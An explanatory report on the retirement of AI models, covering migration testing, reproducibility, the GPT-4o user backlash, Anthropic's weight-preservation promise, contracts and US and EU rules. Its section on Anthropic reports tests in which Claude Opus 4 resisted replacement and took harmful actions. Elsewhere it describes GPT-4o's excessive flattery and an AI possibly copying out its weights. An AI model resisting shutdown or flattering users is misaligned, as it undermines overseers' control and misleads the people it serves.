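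A new model may also refuse different requests. The newer GPT and Claude models in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) refused substantially less often than earlier versions, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. An application that relied on the old model to refuse certain requests might need its own safeguards after a switch.

A migration can still go well, as Verint's did. Casey and colleagues rejected two candidates because they could not reliably produce the required format, but most of the others answered more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku. The company chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement. It was cheaper and faster than Claude 3 Haiku, and its estimated rate of correct answers on Verint's own test questions was 9.8 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 16.2 points. The instructions written for Claude worked well on other models, and attempts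 to improve them brought no clear benefit.

This is consistent with Xu and Wu, because Verint compared overall rates and did not report which answers had got worse. A higher overall rate may be enough for a service whose staff can check an answer before using it. But an insurer that has promised a regulator to handle one kind of claim in a particular way needs to test that kind separately.

### Research that nobody can repeat

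Scientists who need to repeat an experiment need the same model, so even a better replacement does not help them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. About three-fifths of these cases involved GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, both of which OpenAI had scheduled to shut down in October 2026.

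A model can be retired before research that used it is published. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a provider withdrew four of the eight model variants in a study one month after the researchers had tested them. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others will need to reproduce, and storing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper.

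## Users who object to a retirement, and promises to preserve old models

OpenAI's notice periods cover its API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to a model, but not the ChatGPT app. ChatGPT subscribers have no agreement that stops OpenAI from removing a model without notice, and can only complain if it does. In August 2025, complaints led OpenAI to restore a model it had removed.

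### How subscribers got GPT-4o back

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Some subscribers had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

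OpenAI relented within a day. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to its Plus plan and "watch usage to determine how long to support it", as Willison recorded. By 12 August all paying users had GPT-4o in their menu again, but free users did not.

Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, went further in an interview with The Verge, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (2025), saying that OpenAI would want to tell people when and how it was removing GPT-4o, "just like we do in the API".

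OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for other customers, which probably helped the protesters. VentureBeat reported that companies on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan could still choose the old models and that OpenAI had no plans to remove them from the API. Restoring GPT-4o for subscribers therefore meant giving more people access to a model that was already running. Altman also conceded that OpenAI "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

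### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice". It is even harder to reconcile with Turley's comparison to the API, where OpenAI later gave 92 days' notice for the last versions of the same model. Business customers could also keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT for seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it.

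OpenAI said it chose the timing because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) pointed out that 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people. That estimate is rough because OpenAI did not say whether the 0.1% was a share of everyone who uses ChatGPT or only of those who open it on a given day.

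Campaigners called the 0.1% figure misleading. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from February 2026, said that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. Counting free users does lower the percentage. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o, which is still a small minority.

Subscribers willing to move to the API could not keep exactly the same model either. The API offered the ChatGPT version under the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which OpenAI removed on 17 February. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a fixed snapshot of that version, and the newest snapshot it released is from November 2024.

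This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and some in China reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

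The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) describes the vigil in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), its account of the campaign to save GPT-4o. By 11 October 2026, 23,930 people had signed the largest petition, to keep the model available, but only 472 had signed the February petition for its weights. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not replied.

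The August protest therefore won paying users about six more months with GPT-4o. The campaign has won them nothing since.

### What the campaigners asked for

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts under the hashtag #keep4o on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Posts that described the change of model as forced on users were more likely to speak of rights and consent. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may express more grief in public than they feel.

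Wu's study, from August 2026, is much larger. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined each category, refined the definitions in trial rounds, and then had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort the posts. Wu set aside the posts that were too vague to interpret, which left 57,419.

About 40% of these posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way the model responded, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu allowed up to two reasons per post.

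Nearly half of the 57,419 posts made a specific demand. The table shows the main kinds of demand as a share of the posts that made one. A post could count in up to three rows.

| Demand | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Keep or restore access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour or switching users to another model | 21% |
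| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Provide fair notice, migration time and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Preserve the model long term or release it for independent use | 4% |
| Pay compensation or provide other redress | 1% |

OpenAI could meet the most common demand without keeping any model running. Longer notice would probably have satisfied few of these people. Only 12% of the posts asked for a fairer transition, and 48% of those also argued that GPT-4o had no equivalent replacement. Longer notice suits an insurer, which mostly needs time to test a new model, but someone who misses the old model's personality may not want a new one.

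These percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests. They are shares of posts, and the average account wrote almost ten, so a few prolific users could change them considerably. Wu also ran a second search for posts in categories the model tended to miss, which may have raised those categories' shares.

Wu has so far published reliability checks for the reasons but not for the demands in the table. Five models and one person labelled the same 200 posts, and Wu measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the six main reasons, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.76 among the models, and from 0.52 to 0.80 between the person and the models' majority verdict. That is reasonable agreement for short, emotional posts. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini in the API on 14 January 2027, after which other researchers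 will not be able to rerun the original sorting through the API.

Neither study shows what most GPT-4o users wanted, since people who were content to move on had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts also don't establish that GPT-4o was better. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, says that no earlier published study had measured the campaigners' claims about it. The paper interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than "a rational assessment of capability loss". That interpretation fits many of the posts, but not those from people like the creative professional in Lai's sample who said that losing GPT-4o without notice had hurt their business.

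### Protecting users from a model they want to keep

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and Clubic reports that several of the wrongful-death cases involve people who had discussed suicide plans with GPT-4o at length. These are allegations, and they do not establish that restoring the model caused further harm. But restoring it kept a model with a record of excessive agreement in use for six more months, among the people most attached to it.

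Some critics see the campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence of a problem with the model. VentureBeat relays one such view, that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. A model that pleases users at their own expense could attract supporters who make it hard to withdraw. But people also campaign to keep things that are good for them, so the strength of a protest does not show whether a model is harmful.

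OpenAI partly addressed this problem while GPT-4o was still available by letting ChatGPT move conversations about sensitive or emotional topics to another model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Turley confirmed this in September 2025. Many users were angry, but OpenAI kept switching models. In Wu's study, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed this switching or other changes to the model's behaviour.

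O'Brien and colleagues had predicted that customers would resist restrictions on models they relied on, and GPT-4o's users did. But OpenAI gave way only in August 2025, after it had removed the model as part of a product launch. It did not give way over the switching, which it defended as a safety measure. This is only one company's handling of one model, but it gives some reason to think that user pressure delays commercial retirements more easily than safety restrictions.

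### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models used heavily inside the company from then on. GPT-4o's supporters later sought such a promise from OpenAI.

Anthropic gave four reasons for caring about what happens to old models:

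- Some users find a particular model especially useful or appealing, even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers still have things to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

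The tests placed models in fictional situations. When Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced, it usually argued for its survival by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to resist retirement if it does not mean deletion. This is plausible, but the announcement reports no experiment in which a model behaved better after learning that Anthropic would keep its weights.

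Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about how the company develops and deploys future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement but asked Anthropic to give more help to users attached to a model facing retirement. Anthropic then published a support page with advice on switching models, which is useful to those users whether or not a model can have interests.

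### Stored weights are not a running service

Keeping a model's weights is cheap. Grok-1, which xAI released in 2024, has 314 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 628 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard disk.

For an old model to answer even one question, a company has to load the weights onto servers with enough fast memory to hold them and keep the software working as hardware changes. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A chat product also needs an app, the developer's standing instructions and any saved memories of the user. Someone who misses GPT-4o as it was in ChatGPT might not recognise the model without these.

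If Anthropic retires the model behind the insurer's claims assistant, the assistant's requests fail just as they would if Anthropic had erased the weights. Preserving the weights gives the insurer only the possibility that Anthropic will bring the model back. Outside scientists are in a similar position, because they cannot repeat an experiment on weights that only Anthropic can run. The promise to preserve the weights may also lapse if Anthropic closes, which is when customers would lose every Claude model at once.

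For the same reason, Anthropic can still withdraw any model immediately under the promise, including a dangerous one. Preservation may make early withdrawal easier, because a developer with doubts about a model can shut it down, investigate, and restore it if the doubts prove unfounded.

### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published in February, announced that all paying users of Anthropic's chat service would keep access. Programmers could apply to use the model through the API, and Anthropic said it would approve requests liberally. The company chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of its character, and because it had been Anthropic's best-aligned model when it came out.

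For subscribers, keeping Opus 3 available is much better than storing its weights, since they can still talk to the model. But it is weaker than a minimum operating period. Anthropic did not say how long it would keep Opus 3 running, and it said it was not committing to do the same for every future model, so a business would be unwise to rely on this access.

In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and said it would review the model's weekly essays but post them unedited for at least three months. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* objects that such gestures encourage vulnerable people to believe that chatbots are conscious, for the sake of publicity. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's interview answers can depend on the context and on how far it trusts the company.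 The Decoder's objection applies to the interviews and the blog, but much less to storing the weights or letting researchers use an old model.

### Should a developer keep a dangerous model?

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that Anthropic's four reasons for keeping weights together make a considerable case. He finds the research argument uncontroversial and would take some precautions over model welfare. He calls the attachment of GPT-4o's admirers misguided, but understands why a company would want to please them. He also reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed Anthropic's policy enthusiastically but wanted the company to do more.

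He rejects the argument about models that resist replacement, saying that if people have to adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise do something dangerous, they should not have deployed that AI. This is a good reason not to rely on preservation as a safeguard. But Anthropic had already deployed models that resisted replacement in tests, and an inexpensive measure that might reduce this behaviour could still be worth taking alongside better training.

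Häggström's main objection is that the promise also covers dangerous models. He imagines Anthropic discovering after release that a model is extremely capable at designing biological weapons or improving itself. Anthropic could shut the model down, but while the weights exist, someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that it should not have made the promise if such a case is plausible.

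The announcement has no exception for a model like this, so on its face it rules out the most drastic deployment correction, destroying every copy. A reader who commented on Häggström's post suggested keeping the weights offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study what had gone wrong, and deleting them after a fixed time. Offline storage would fit Anthropic's promise, because the company never said it would keep the weights ready to run, but deleting them would break it. Anthropic could fix this by adding a narrow exception for models too dangerous to store, with little harm to the users and researchers it wants to help.

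### Other developers

No other large developer appears to have made a similar promise to keep the weights of all its released models. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, which helps companies with large budgets but not individual subscribers.

*Open Source GPT-4o*, another petition, cites xAI as a better example because it published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. Publishing weights protects users better than keeping them in a private archive, but these two releases do not commit xAI to publishing later models.

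The July coalition argued that GPT-4o's weights are safe to publish because OpenAI had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings don't cover the harm alleged in the lawsuits, which concerns what the model said to distressed people over long conversations. If OpenAI published the weights, people could run GPT-4o on their own computers, where OpenAI could no longer move such a conversation to another model.

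## Contract and regulatory terms on continued service

Standard contracts usually give a business that builds on a hosted model little protection if the model becomes unavailable. Solicitors Journal (2026) summarised a study of AI vendors' standard terms by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, and concluded that most of those terms leave the customer with all the risk of a sudden government restriction.

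Many providers can end the contract "for convenience", meaning without giving a reason, and can suspend the service where the law requires it. Some can also change their list of supported countries during the contract. Providers often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside their control that excuses them from meeting their obligations, though the customer usually still has to pay.

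### The clauses that matter

The table lists the clauses that most affect continued service. Wording varies between contracts, so the last column gives the usual position.

| Clause | What it does | Can the provider withdraw a model the same day for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Service-level agreement | Promises a share of time the service will work, and a remedy if it does not | Yes, at the cost of the remedy |
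| Suspension right | Lets the provider cut off access for listed reasons | Yes, if safety or security is a listed reason |
| Change of service | Lets the provider alter or replace parts of the service | Yes, unless the clause requires notice |
| Termination for convenience | Lets a party end the contract without a reason | Only if the clause requires no notice |
| Compliance with law | Requires each party to obey the law | Yes, if a law or order requires the withdrawal |
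| Force majeure | Excuses failures caused by events outside a party's control | Probably, after a government order; doubtful for the developer's own decision |
| Transition assistance | Keeps the service going while the customer moves elsewhere | Not until the transition ends, unless the clause has an exception |

A developer that withdraws a model under an order is better protected than one that does so on its own judgement. If a developer discovers that its model helps attackers write malware, but no authority has ordered it to act, a right to suspend "where required by law" would not apply. Force majeure probably wouldn't either, because the developer chose to release the model and is now choosing to withdraw it. The developer would need a suspension clause that covers safety risks or a broad right to change the service. Without either, a customer could claim that the withdrawal broke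 the contract.

Customers can ask for terms that share the burden of a model's withdrawal without delaying the developer's decision or preventing it. Solicitors Journal suggests proper notice of regulatory changes, a duty to restore the service quickly once that is possible, a right to leave without penalty if an essential model becomes unavailable, and a lower fee if the provider falls back to a less capable model.

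Vendors will negotiate these terms if a deal is large or strategic enough. The insurer's deal probably isn't. Its software company would also have to get the terms from the cloud platform before offering them to the insurer.

### What 99.9% availability promises

In a service-level agreement, a provider typically promises that a service will work for a stated percentage of each month. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a promise of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure. If the provider suspends the service for 18 days of that month, availability falls to 40%. Measured over a whole year instead, availability with the same suspension would be about 95%.

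The usual remedy for missed availability is a credit against the customer's bill, and it is often the only remedy under the contract. Suppose an insurer's contract gives a credit of 25% of the monthly bill whenever monthly availability falls below 99%, and its assistant handles 10,000 claims a month at 15 cents each. In a month with an 18-day suspension, the assistant would handle about 4,000 claims. The bill would be $600 and the credit $150.

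Claims handlers would have to deal with the other 6,000 claims unaided. If each took an extra 20 minutes, that would add 2,000 hours of work. The $150 would go to the software company, which may not owe the insurer anything.

The customer may receive no credit, because service-level agreements commonly exclude planned maintenance, force majeure and any suspension the contract permits. If one of these exclusions covers the 18 days, the provider has met its 99.9% commitment even though the model was unavailable for more than half the month.

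A service-level agreement does little to discourage a provider from withdrawing a dangerous model, because the credits the provider would owe customers for the downtime are too small to affect the decision. The agreement protects customers against careless operation, such as too few servers or a badly tested update.

### When one model disappears and the rest stay up

A provider can keep its promise about a service while the only model a customer uses is gone. Suppose a cloud platform offers ten equally popular models. One is unavailable for 18 days of a 30-day month, and the other nine work perfectly. The platform's availability depends on how the contract measures it:

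| Measure | Availability |
|---|---|
| Share of time when at least one model works | 100% |
| Average across all ten models | 94% |
| The missing model alone | 40% |

The provider has kept its 99.9% promise under the first measure and broken it under the second, but the second understates the effect on a customer that had no service for 18 days. Only the third measure reflects what happened to the insurer.

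A contract's technical definition of failure can also exclude the errors caused by a retirement. Many cloud contracts count only server errors, which indicate a fault on the provider's side. A request for a retired Claude model returns a 404 error, which is classed as a fault in the request. Under such a contract, the insurer's assistant could fail on every claim without lowering the measured availability. If the provider redirects requests to a newer model, as Google often does, each request succeeds and there is no failure to count.

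A change-of-service clause can also let the provider replace a model without breaching the contract. If the contract defines the service as access to the provider's models, and lets the provider add and remove models, then replacing one is part of the service the customer bought.

To avoid this, a customer has to name the snapshot it depends on, get the provider to commit to keeping it available until a set date, and have availability measured for that snapshot alone. The provider would probably charge for this. It should also insist on a safety exception, because suddenly withdrawing a model is much harder to reconcile with a promise about that model than with a promise about a whole catalogue.

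### EU financial firms and DORA

An insurer in the European Union can ask its technology suppliers for more than most businesses can because of a regulation called the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since January 2025, DORA has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, so a supplier that wants these firms as customers has to accept those terms.

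Article 28 requires an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a "critical or important" function, broadly one whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, services or compliance with its licence. Claims handling would probably qualify at most insurers. The insurer must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must write and test an exit plan, identify alternatives and prepare for the supplier's sudden failure.

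Article 30 of DORA requires contracts for critical or important functions to include a "mandatory adequate transition period", during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves to another supplier or takes the work in-house. DORA doesn't set the length in days, but the period must allow a migration "consistent with the complexity of the service provided". An insurer that needs 112 days to change models therefore has a good argument for a transition period at least that long.

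The software company may find this hard to promise if the developer gives it only 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The company could cover the gap by arranging to get the same model from a second source, such as Bedrock for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

DORA's transition period also does not fit the ordinary retirement of a model, because it applies when the insurer leaves its supplier. When a developer retires a model, the insurer's contract usually continues. The software company moves the assistant to a new model and keeps providing the service, though the assistant may make different mistakes.

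A more useful part of Article 30 requires the supplier to notify the insurer of any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. The insurer could write into its contract that a change of model is such a development, and set service levels for accuracy on its own test claims as well as for uptime.

Neither article contains an exception for safety withdrawals. In most cases the supplier wouldn't need one, because DORA protects the service, not a particular model. If a developer withdraws a dangerous model, the software company can meet its duty by switching the assistant to another model the same day. The duty becomes a problem only when no other model can do the work. The insurer would then depend on the contingency measures that Article 28 requires it to prepare, and the two companies might dispute whether the supplier had broken the contract. They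 could avoid that dispute by agreeing on a narrow safety exception beforehand. If the exception were very broad, a supervisor might decide that it didn't leave an "adequate" transition period.

### Switching under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act covers customers in every industry, and its main rules have applied since September 2025. Article 25 sets out the terms on switching providers that a contract for a "data processing service" must include. Data processing services include cloud services, such as software used over the internet. They probably include hosted models too, although legislators wrote the definition for cloud computing in general.

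The contract can require a customer that wants to leave to give at most two months' notice. A transition period of up to 30 days follows, during which the provider must give reasonable help, take care to maintain business continuity and continue the service. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can extend the transition to up to seven months, but it must justify the delay and keep the service running. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. After the transition ends, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

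These rules help a customer leave a provider, but not keep a model. Suppose the developer gives the software company 60 days' notice of a retirement, and the software company asks to switch providers the same day. With the longest notice period for switching and a 30-day transition, the switch takes about 90 days, but the model stops working after 60. Article 25 requires the provider to continue the services "under the contract". If the contract lets the provider retire models, the provider probably does not have to keep this model running for the last 30 days.

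The customer can take its data and some other digital assets, but not the developer's model. The insurer could move its claim files and instructions to the new provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* both state that "Customer Content is Customer’s Confidential Information", which keeps the claim files private but does not oblige the provider to keep the model available.

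Article 25 has no exception for safety withdrawals either, but it would rarely obstruct one. The transition starts only when a customer asks to leave, and the provider can usually continue the service with a different model. It is harder if the developer withdraws the only model a customer can use while that customer is partway through a switch. The provider would then have to tell the customer about known risks to continuity, and would probably rely on its suspension clause for the withdrawal.

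### The US government's draft of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other US federal agencies buy goods and services. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft clause for AI contracts that covered model retirement. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, reported that contractors would have to give the government access to both the old model and the new one before retiring the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one.

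GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) only required the contractor to "use reasonable effort" to provide the overlap. A contractor that asked the developer for more time and got none might well have complied.

The draft also did not define major and minor versions, so the time an agency had for testing could depend on how the developer numbered a release. The step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 looks minor, but Xu and Wu found that it made some answers reliably worse.

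An overlap is more useful than the same number of days' notice, because staff can put the same case to both models and compare the answers. If the insurer had 30 days of overlap, it could complete the four weeks in which its claims handlers compare drafts, but it would have no time for the six weeks of testing that should come first. If it had 15 days, it could not finish even the comparison.

The March draft also made the contractor responsible for its AI suppliers' compliance with the clause, and the clause overrode any conflicting commercial agreement. A contractor therefore could not use a developer's shorter retirement schedule as an excuse. An agency and a contractor could also agree to change the overlap rules for a particular order. An agency with a complicated system could have negotiated a 112-day overlap, and one that didn't care which model it used could have given up the overlap.

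### Could a contractor withdraw a model for safety under the March draft?

The March draft had no emergency exception, but its rules on retirement could still have allowed an immediate withdrawal. The draft required only reasonable effort to provide the overlap, and keeping a dangerous model running for another month would be hard to call reasonable. It also required 30 days' notice of certain changes to the AI systems a contractor had disclosed, but only if those changes were "planned".

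The licence terms were more of an obstacle to retiring or pausing a model. The contractor had to grant the government an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system during the contract "for any lawful Government purpose". The system was also not allowed to refuse a request because of the contractor's or a supplier's "discretionary policies", although the contractor did not have to retrain the model.

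The irrevocable licence probably covered the AI system as a whole, since the same clause was written on the expectation that contractors would discontinue individual models. A government lawyer might still have argued that the licence ruled out any suspension.

The draft's ban on refusals could have caused more trouble. A developer that found a fault might have preferred to block one dangerous use and leave everything else working, but that block could have counted as a refusal based on discretionary policy. The draft might therefore have made a small restriction riskier for the contractor than withdrawing the model and offering a successor.

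### What the June redraft kept

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026. It covers only large language models that process government data, and excludes models built into common commercial products such as word processors. The table compares the terms on continued service. The June column draws on accounts by three law firms and a contractors' association: *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026); *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026); PilieroMazza (2026); and *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026).

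| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between old and new model | Reasonable effort; 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | The same |
| Notice of planned changes | 30 days, for changes to disclosed AI systems or to suppliers | 30 days, expressly including replacement of a model |
| Notice of changes that weaken safeguards or accuracy | Within 7 days of identifying them | The same |
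| Emergencies | No separate rule | Notice immediately, or as soon as practicable |
| Changes for a particular order | Both parties can agree them | The government's contracting officer must authorise them in writing |
| Government's licence | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Irrevocable, for the purposes of the contract only |

The June rule on overlap keeps the March text's periods and reasonable-effort standard, but it makes clear that a contractor planning to replace a model must tell the government 30 days ahead, whether or not it can arrange an overlap. PilieroMazza's description of the June rule as far less burdensome than the earlier version therefore does not fit the March text.

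The emergency rule makes an immediate safety withdrawal easier to defend because a contractor can act first and notify the government afterwards. According to Letson and colleagues, the contractor must also describe any available way to fix the problem or return to the earlier version.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on refusals survived. Pullin and colleagues, of Jenner & Block, write that GSA removed it, while Letson and colleagues list it among the largely unchanged terms. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) gives some support to Jenner & Block's reading. It objects to the word "irrevocable" in the June licence, but its discussion of the licence does not mention a ban on refusals, which the alliance's members would have had good reason to oppose.

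The clause still appears to be a draft. GSA said in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the notice that accompanied the June text, that it wanted comments before deciding on further action. It mentioned formal rulemaking and a "deviation", an approved departure from its normal purchasing rules. The comment period closed on 3 August. Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add the final clause to existing contracts all at once, through a routine update of its main purchasing programme.

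### What contractors objected to

Most companies that sell AI services to the government do not make the models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to federal agencies, argued that such a contractor cannot give 30 days' notice of a change it doesn't know about. The contractor may learn of a new model only from the developer's release notes, and it cannot require earlier notice.

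Google's switch from Gemini 3.7 Flash to a successor supports this objection. Google announced the switch after it had begun, so a contractor that relied on the model could not have given the government any advance notice, let alone 30 days.

The June draft tries to solve this by passing duties along the supply chain. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a separate supplementary clause for each of four roles: the developer of the model, the company that hosts it, the company that adapts it for a particular use, and the company that delivers the finished product. The contractor either puts the relevant clause into its contract with each supplier or gets a signed statement that the supplier has met the requirements.

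The Coalition replied that the large developers use standard, non-negotiable terms and do not sign such statements for individual customers. It asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover. This would be fair to the contractor, but the agency would be no better protected than the insurer, because no company in the chain would owe the agency a fixed period of notice.

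BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Databricks, said that a contractor that licenses a model from a supplier cannot promise the government irrevocable access, because the supplier might end the arrangement. BSA also warned that the word "irrevocable" in the licence could limit a contractor's ability to suspend a customer that misuses the service.

The Pentagon buys heavily through GSA's contracts. BSA pointed to a law under which the Pentagon may require commercial subcontracts to include only clauses from an approved list. Once the Pentagon publishes that list, a developer might owe notice on a civilian agency's order but not on a military order under the same contract.

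#### Emergency fixes and routine updates

BSA said that a 30-day wait could delay urgent security fixes and expose government systems to known weaknesses. That would be a serious fault, but the June draft seems to avoid most of it by applying the 30-day rule to planned changes and setting a separate rule for emergencies. BSA wanted an explicit exemption for security updates, which would remove any doubt about whether a fix that a developer prepares over several days counts as a planned change.

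The definition of a "material change" attracted a stronger objection. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), written for small software companies, quotes it as including "any modification that could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. Almost any software update could affect at least one of these. ACT says modern systems have many components that may each change several times a day, and that contractors could not collect and report every change.

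A rule this broad might also work against the agencies it is meant to protect, because an official who gets hundreds of notices a month could easily overlook the one announcing that a model will be retired.

BSA proposed limiting notice to changes that harm security, the handling of government data or functions the customer relies on. Retiring a model that an agency uses should still qualify. But BSA also wanted to let contractors give notice through ordinary release notes instead of writing to each contracting officer. An agency would then have to watch the provider's website, as most commercial customers do now. Kim's finding that most programmers migrate late is a reason to keep individual notices for retirements.

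#### Open-weight models

The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, told GSA that passing duties to the developers of open-weight models would be unworkable (PSC, 2026). It also asked GSA to phase in the clause. ACT wanted an exemption for open-weight developers that do not host services. A developer that has published a model's weights may have no contract with the companies that use them, and may not know that an agency is one of the users.

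Such an exemption would have little effect on continued service to the government. The developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, so the agency mainly needs notice from whoever hosts it. A withdrawal for safety reasons would also have to come from the host or the contractor.

The Coalition suggested that GSA instead negotiate terms directly with the large commercial developers and give contractors a list of the companies that had accepted. The duty to give notice would then fall on the companies that decide when to retire a model, and GSA could agree with each of them in advance on which safety problems justify withdrawing a model immediately.

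## Governments that order a developer to keep supplying or to stop

A government can override the notice periods and contracts that a developer has agreed to with its customers. In 2026 the US government gave Anthropic two orders with opposite aims. In February the Pentagon banned Claude as a security risk but told Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day.

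| | Pentagon, February 2026 | Commerce Department, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order to Anthropic | Keep supplying the military for up to six months, then stop | Stop all access by foreign nationals |
| Where the models ran | On military and contractors' systems | On servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controlled |
| Could Anthropic cut off access? | No | Yes |
| Time to prepare | 180 days | None |
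| Outcome | The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October | Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July |

### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. When the dispute broke out, Anthropic was the only AI company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The military mostly used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human input.

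Judge Rita Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

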